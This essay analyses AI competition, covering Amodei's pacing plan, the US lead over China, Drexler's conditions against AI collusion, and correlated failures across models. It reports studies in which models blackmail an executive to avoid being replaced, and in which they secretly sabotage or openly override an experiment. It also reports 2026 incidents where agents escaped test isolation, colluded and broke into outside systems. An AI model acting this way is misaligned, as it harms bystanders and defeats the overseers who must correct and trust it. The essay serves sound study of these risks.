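Meta also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). He used the delay to suggest that companies could manage without an industry-wide slowdown. It shows that a company some way behind the leaders can hold a model back, but one delay is weak support for relying on every company to do the same.

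### Does the lead over China limit a slowdown?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with Zuckerberg. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom and that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He did not ask anyone to stop training. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment.

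In a passage that Qian quotes, he also says that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over "authoritarian regimes", mainly China. If they slow down more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

If Chinese progress continues at full speed, American developers who are six months ahead and slow to half their usual pace would lose half a month of their lead every month, so it would last a year. They would make six months of progress in that year, gaining six months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain the same six months. Amodei wants a year or two, and the lead is too short for that even if it is six to nine months, as the former White House adviser David Sacks claimed in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

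The calculation changes if Chinese developers depend on American ones. They learn partly from American models' answers and published methods, so a slower frontier would give them less to learn from. If their pace fell to 80 percent while the Americans worked at 50 percent, a six-month lead would last 20 months, leaving ten extra months for safety. These percentages are invented, and no one has measured the real effect. But Amodei's limit holds only if the effect is zero, which is unlikely given how much distillation Anthropic itself reports.

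In ChinaTalk in December 2026, Qian objected to how people use the limit. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. American policy implied that a larger lead was always better. She warned that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development, since no lead would ever be large enough.

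She also thinks people overrate China's advantages in talent and data. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China has a huge supply of data, but Chinese companies have little incentive to share what they collect, and only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, so developers on both sides train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

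Qian objects to using a country's lead as a reason for delay without ever saying how large the lead needs to be. She doesn't refute the argument that a country that slows down alone will eventually lose its lead, however exaggerated its fears about the other country may be. Amodei's essay is open to her objection, because he wants the lead to be as large as possible and doesn't say what size would be enough. Anthropic also has a position to defend, since its earlier paper on AI leadership in 2028 argued that democracies must stay ahead and gave their advantage in computing power as a central reason for confidence.

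Competition limits how much a developer can slow down, but most precautions slow a developer very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would set American developers back perhaps 1 or 2 percent, while their advantage in computing power is tenfold. If a precaution slowed progress by 2 percent, a year of it would shorten the lead by about a week. A developer can reasonably cite competition with China as a reason not to stop for a year, but that doesn't justify skipping a test.

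### Trying to slow down together

Amodei proposed that companies and governments slow down together in three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to its systems so they could check whether it kept its promises. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China.

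Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. This is the clearest case so far of competition pushing developers towards more caution. It also addresses the problem of trust, since a company that can verify its rival's precautions has less reason to drop its own. But in the racing model, teams become more reckless when they know exactly how capable the others are, so evaluators should report on a developer's precautions without revealing its progress.

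Support for Amodei did not extend to his whole plan. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman endorsed pacing and the evaluators, while Elon Musk simply wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse, but the race would continue where outsiders cannot see it.

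Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. It forbids rivals to agree to produce less, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks similar. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules a few days before his essay appeared. Such rules would bind every developer in the country, so none would fall behind a domestic rival by obeying them.

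Neither government welcomed the idea at first. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. On 25 September, the two governments nevertheless announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, and planned another exchange by November. This falls far short of an agreement on the pace of AI development, but talking about incidents could build some of the trust such an agreement would need.

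Four days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Experience in earlier industries suggests that enforcement matters. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's voluntary safety programme with the nuclear power industry's, which is generally considered more successful. One likely reason is that the nuclear programme works with a government regulator that can impose penalties.

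Pressure also came from inside the companies. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. On 5 October, New York's City Council heard evidence about AI risks from people who worked in the industry or had recently left it. On 4 October, Trump had chosen Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to legislation and Anthropic's voluntary measures. Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that this matters more when many developers can build it. He also defended Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices push others to adopt them. For example, when a recruit chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asked the recruit to tell the companies they had turned down. He said those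 companies almost always took more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

Competition could plausibly encourage caution in this way, but the main evidence that it does is Amodei's own account. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepted that the effect exists but objected that Anthropic stays influential by building ever more capable models, which also pushes its rivals to build them faster. If even Anthropic's standards are too low, as thezvi believes, better practices across the industry may not make up for the time lost to faster development.

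Anthropic's actions that autumn partly support this objection. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October, and the company released Fable 5.2 within two months of Amodei's first essay. Much of the work on that model may have been finished before he wrote the essay, and he had asked for time to make models safe, not for an end to new ones. But neither the embedded evaluators nor the White House accord limits how fast a developer may go.

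## Do rival AI systems check one another or fail together?

Rival AI systems can check one another only if they tend to fail at different times and the ones still working properly can contain the failures of the others. On tests with known answers, language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Dangerous behaviour varies more between models, although some kinds have appeared in models from several companies at once.

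### Why rivals might keep one another in check

Robin Hanson thought economists already understood much of the problem. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Christiano, he treated an AI as an agent in the economist's sense, someone paid to act for an employer. An agent who knows things the employer cannot see may charge too much or do the job badly.

Hanson saw no reason for these losses to grow faster than the value of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI does work worth $100 and people lose $10 of it to unfaithful service. If more capable AI doubles both figures, people keep $180 instead of $90. They would be worse off only if the losses grew by more than the value of the work, and he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that predicted this. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest losses. Hanson gave the example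 of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that cleverer ones would leave the child worse off.

Hanson's list of what makes agents hard to manage suggests that rival AIs might expose one another's faults, though he did not argue this himself. Agents are harder to manage when other agents cannot see what they know and do, and when they can easily coordinate. An employer should therefore prefer several agents who can observe one another and have trouble coordinating. We can't tell from the literature on human agents whether AIs will be like that. Hanson's argument is also about typical agents, and a single dangerous AI could do great harm if the faithful ones failed to stop it.

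Drexler explained how people could prevent AIs from making deals with one another. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a section of his 2019 report, describes an arrangement in which some AI systems compete to propose plans and others to find faults in them. People choose a plan, specialised systems carry out parts of it, and further systems monitor the work and report back. People would not have to trust any single system, because a dishonest one could succeed only with the help of the systems that check it. Drexler listed six conditions that affect whether a dishonest system would get that help.

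| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | there are few | there are many |
| Defectors | the plan works without everybody | one defector ruins the plan |
| Similarity | systems share a history and aims | they have different histories and opposed aims |
| Communication | any two can exchange information | information flows only through limited channels |
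| Decisions | they repeat, and others can see them | each happens once, with little visible |
| Knowledge | all the systems know their common situation | they lack shared knowledge of it |

Drexler argued that good engineering already favours the right-hand column. Someone who wants reliable answers will use varied systems and critics anyway, and any one critic might expose a lie. Someone who wants stable results will apply a fixed model to each problem without letting it remember earlier ones, so it cannot reciprocate another system's past help.

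Critics reply that systems much cleverer than people would see that they could all gain by cooperating, and would find ways to do so that the designers had not foreseen. Copies of one model might not need to negotiate, since each could predict what the others would do. The largest models have also learned from much of the same text, so it would be hard to keep them ignorant of their situation. A designer can partly answer this objection by counting all copies of a model as one source of information and restricting what they can send one another. But Drexler claimed only that people can build systems in which collusion fails. A market of rival companies doesn't automatically meet his conditions, and nobody is responsible for making sure it does.

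### How many systems could fail at once

The best-known case for pessimism is Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes two ways people could lose control to many AI systems without any one of them taking over first.

Part one of the essay traces the problem to the limits of what developers can measure. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to check, but it is much harder to train an AI to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her. As AI improves, society therefore gets better at reaching measurable targets than at getting what people want. For example, companies increase their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. Having many developers does not help much, since all of them train their systems on what they can measure.

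In part two, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as doing so gains them influence. Then a shock, perhaps a war or a natural disaster, leads some systems to stop cooperating. An automated company might keep its customers' money, or an automated police force might resist being switched off. Each failure weakens the institutions that had made good behaviour worthwhile, so more systems defect. Christiano feared that people would eventually be unable to recover from such a "correlated automation failure".

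The systems in part two fail together for two reasons. Developers trained them in similar ways, so they share a flaw, and one system's failure can set off another's. The second reason could cause a chain of failures even among systems with quite different flaws.

A reader objected that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, which gives them a reason to police the others. This is a serious objection, and great powers sometimes keep order in a similar way. But a system that keeps order to protect its own influence is useful to people only while its interests coincide with theirs, and it would be very unlikely to give up that influence afterwards.

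Christiano was less pessimistic than the essay may suggest. In the discussion below it, he wrote that people would most likely solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe. If they did not, he thought they would probably still build AIs that avoided open violence for a long time and helped defend people against other AIs. He expected this defence to break down eventually, but quite late.

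Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that humans would keep partial control of AI for long. He expected people with fairly well aligned AI to use it to improve alignment further, and people who could no longer correct their AI to lose everything. But he could imagine humans losing control in some countries and keeping it in others. In his example, AI systems take over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI and robot army remain under human control, and all three states survive. Humans keep a place in that world only because the failures were not perfectly correlated.

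Wei Dai, a third participant, pointed out that rivalry could also reduce the number of separate systems. AIs might cooperate so much more easily than people do that merging them would be worthwhile. If one country therefore let a single AI run its whole economy, others might do the same to keep up, and one of those AIs could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Economic incentives are another reason to expect similar systems. Training a frontier model costs far more than running copies of it, so most organisations will adapt an existing model, and those that build their own will tend to copy what has already worked. Distillation makes models even more alike. But developers who use the same basic method still add different data and instructions at the end of training, and nobody knows how much that last stage shapes a model's aims.

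Variety among AI systems would also make an early warning more likely, because a clumsy or impatient system would probably misbehave early. Similar deceptive systems could all wait for the same good opportunity.

### What independence is worth

Suppose five AI systems each fail 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). If one flaw causes every failure, all five fail together 10 percent of the time, which is 10,000 times as often. Optimists and pessimists disagree about where real AI systems fall between these two cases.

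Real systems are somewhere in between. Let *q* be the chance of a shared cause that makes every system fail, and *r* the chance that a given system fails by itself when the shared cause is absent. With *n* systems, the chance that all of them fail is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*ⁿ

The table compares three cases. In each of them, a given system fails 10 percent of the time overall.

| Out of five systems | Independent failures | 1 percent chance of a shared cause | One flaw causes every failure |
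|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 41% | 39% | 10% |
| At least three fail | 0.9% | 1.6% | 10% |
| All five fail | 0.001% | 1.0% | 10% |

In the middle case, nine out of ten of a system's failures have causes the other systems don't share, so the systems would look almost independent to anyone who watched them for a while. Yet all five fail together a thousand times as often as they would if they were independent. Adding developers would hardly help. Ten independent systems would have a one in ten billion chance of all failing together, but a 1 percent chance of a shared cause would keep that figure at 1 percent.

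Dung and Mai make a similar point about the methods developers use to align a single AI. Every method fails under some conditions, so developers increasingly combine several, but this helps only to the extent that the methods' failures are uncorrelated.

However, the top row of the table shows a 41 percent chance that at least one of five independent systems fails, four times the chance for five identical ones. If one failed system could cause a catastrophe before the others reacted, five independent developers would be more dangerous than one. Independent failures make the world safer only if the working systems, or the people using them, can contain the one that failed.

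### Shared mistakes

Multiple-choice tests provide the largest body of evidence on whether models fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They restricted the count to those questions because two accurate models will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common.

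On Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

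On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies, so having different developers was poor evidence that models were independent. Accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. The most accurate models, which people would most want to use as checks on one another, had the most similar errors.

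Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. Someone counting developers would have treated them as separate.

Some of the agreement between models may come from the tests. A very accurate model misses mainly hard questions, and these may have one especially tempting wrong answer or a mistaken answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of these, all 37 gave the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. That is far more agreement than chance would produce, but the models still split on most of the 160 questions.

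Newer models also share mistakes, although the evidence is thin. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. On six of them, all four models tested were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to give it consistently, so asking again would not have revealed the mistake. But one of the comparisons used only 12 questions that both models got wrong, and its result was not statistically significant.

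These errors matter for oversight because developers already use AI models to grade other models. If the grader makes the same mistake as the model it grades, it marks the wrong answer as correct. At the average rate on Helm, a grader would approve about 60 of every 100 answers to questions that both models got wrong, compared with 33 if the models chose their wrong answers at random. Kim and colleagues found that every grader they tried overrated models less accurate than itself, and often overrated those from its own company most. Graders also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they could not recognise correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. A weak but honest checker may therefore raise false alarms about a stronger system, and people may learn to ignore it.

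Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a language model, picked at random from the same set, to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20 percent of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been unrelated. Part of that is reasonable, since any competent firm would reject applicants who suit a job badly. However, the ways the models' ratings differed from the researchers' own were also strongly correlated.

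### Shared misbehaviour

Two models could share a false belief about chemistry and still pursue different aims, so errors on exams are only indirect evidence about misalignment. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested misalignment more directly by putting 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In the main test, the model learned that the company was about to replace it with a system with opposite goals, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The researchers ran the test 100 times per model and counted how often each model resorted to blackmail.

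| Developer | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 96% (Claude Opus 4) | 10% (Claude Haiku 3.5) |
| Google | 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 95% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-4.1) | 15% (GPT-4o) |
| xAI | 80% (Grok 3 Beta) | only one model tested |
| DeepSeek | 79% (DeepSeek-R1) | only one model tested |
| Alibaba | 9% (Qwen3-235B) | only one model tested |
| Meta | about 0% (Llama 4 Maverick) | only one model tested |

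Twelve of the 16 models blackmailed the executive in more than half of their runs. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers argued that this consistency pointed to a basic risk in this kind of AI rather than a quirk of any one company's approach. The Alibaba model rarely blackmailed the executive. The Meta model never did under the original prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12 percent. Rates also varied widely among Anthropic's models and among OpenAI's, so a customer could have inferred little about how a model would behave from knowing that either company had made it.

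High failure rates can keep AI systems from checking one another even when their runs are uncorrelated. If Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1 each faced this situation separately and acted independently at their measured rates, all five would blackmail somebody 46 percent of the time. The common cause is the situation, which pushes every model toward blackmail.

The researchers deliberately closed off honest ways for the model to reach its goal, so that blackmail seemed to be the only way left. When the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals, they saw no misbehaviour of this kind. Anthropic also said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. The results show that models from rival companies can fail in the same way under pressure, but not how often they face that pressure in real work.

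A follow-up a year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found less uniform behaviour. It gave 12 newer models the role of a research agent at an AI company that had decided to run an experiment despite objections. The researchers ran each model through the scenario 20 times and recorded whether it interfered with the experiment without permission and whether it told anybody.

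Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 made one secret change, and the other ten models made none in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common, with all 12 models doing it at least twice and Claude Opus 4.6 doing it 13 times. So all the models sometimes overrode their instructions, but only Gemini regularly hid it. That is fairly hopeful, because people can respond to interference they know about, and other systems could in principle have reported the one that was lying.

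These numbers are not a reliable ranking of the models. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and developed this one mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a different scenario might have produced bad behaviour in another model. The sample is also small, and a model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16 percent. In 12 of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test. This happened more often than with any other model, so its behaviour here may be a weaker guide to what it would do in real work.

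Lynch and colleagues describe other cases in the same collection in which models mislabelled records of AI behaviour to influence what happened later. They also list protecting another model among the motives that can lead an AI to disobey its users. If such motives are common, people could not assume that one company's model would report misbehaviour by another's. Yet the researchers relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to classify the runs, and also checked transcripts by hand. Some use of AI to inspect AI is probably unavoidable, because there is too much material for people to read.

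### Companies testing one another's models

For now, rival companies are better placed than rival AIs to expose faults. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. The tests covered flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. Anthropic ran them with some of the models' external safeguards switched off.

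*Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (Techzine, 2025) reports that neither company found a seriously misaligned model. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic had found and published weaknesses in a rival's models, as optimists about competition would hope.

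A rival's tests are valuable mainly because they differ from the developer's own. A developer that keeps using the same tests may train its models, even unintentionally, to pass those tests rather than to behave well in general. OpenAI (2025) gave a similar reason for the exercise, saying it helped ensure that each company's models faced new and challenging scenarios.

The arrangement required both companies' consent, though. They chose which tests to run, released their findings on the same day, and examined only models that were already public. Anthropic's blackmail tests needed less cooperation, and in them its own Claude Opus 4 tied with a Google model for the highest blackmail rate. But rivals cannot run even those tests on a model that its developer has not released.

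### The incidents of 2026

Tests examine one system at a time, but many of the dangers in a multipolar world come from interactions between systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides these dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Systems miscoordinate when they have compatible aims but get in each other's way. They conflict when they have opposed aims and harm one another or bystanders, and they collude when they cooperate although people need them to act independently. Preventing collusion would solve only part of the problem, because a world of many AIs could avoid it and still suffer badly from conflict.

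Collusion between agents was hypothetical until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

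Several of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion were present. The agents came from one developer, had similar tasks, and could communicate freely once their isolation failed. About 500 agents stayed out, but the attack still went ahead. Drexler recommended limiting communication, and OpenAI had meant to do so, which suggests that this safeguard is hard to maintain in practice. The incident is a strong reason not to count copies of a model as separate checks, but it was not a fair test of Drexler's whole proposal, which also calls for varied systems with opposed roles.

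On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three real organisations' systems during badly configured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

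Agents from the two leading developers attacked outsiders within a few months of each other. This looks like correlated failure, but the common cause need not be a shared flaw in the models' aims. Both companies were testing models that had recently become capable of serious hacking, and their tests failed to keep the agents away from real targets. If two developers hire the same testing company, one badly configured test can cause incidents at both. Better test design would prevent that kind of failure, but it would not correct misaligned aims that the models shared.

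Meta's delay of a Muse model adds little to the pattern, because it was a precaution and not an attack.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack of 11 to 13 July, gave the first public warning on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published independent investigations in late August. In the Anthropic case, public disclosure came about three months after the earliest of the tests.

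These checks worked, but slowly, and they came from a victim, outside researchers and the developers themselves. The incidents are therefore little evidence of whether one company's AI would resist another's. They stopped well short of catastrophe, as one would expect of early failures under Garfinkel's picture of gradual progress, and they led both companies to pause some of their work. Taking a week to identify the attacker was tolerable in July 2026, but it might not be if the agents were much more capable or had been trying to hide.

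### What open weights change

Open-weight models make outside checking much easier. Researchers can test such a model without asking its developer, look inside it, and repeat an experiment on the same system years later. Kim and colleagues, for example, knew which models on the Hugging Face leaderboard used the same base architecture, and could show that pairs of these models agreed on their errors about 8 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. They could not do this for Helm, because many of its models are proprietary and their developers do not consistently publish such details.

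Open release also gives people a checker that no frontier developer controls. A hospital or a government could run an open model on its own computers to review the work of a closed one. But the best open models are months behind the best closed ones, and a grader weaker than the model it grades tends to mark good answers wrong. Open models would be more useful for catching crude misbehaviour than for judging the most advanced work.

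Publishing a model's parameters does not add another independent model. If 200 companies adapt the same open model, all 200 products may share a hidden flaw. Any of those companies could find the flaw and warn the others, so an open model gets more scrutiny than a closed one. But attackers can study the same parameters, and an attack that works on one product may work on many of the others.

Open-weight models differ most from company-hosted ones after somebody finds a serious fault. A company that runs its model on its own computers can switch it off for everybody, as OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they had done. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. Governments could press cloud companies to stop running the largest models, which few people can run at home. That would not stop people from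 running a model small enough for a single computer, or stop data centres in a country that declined to cooperate.
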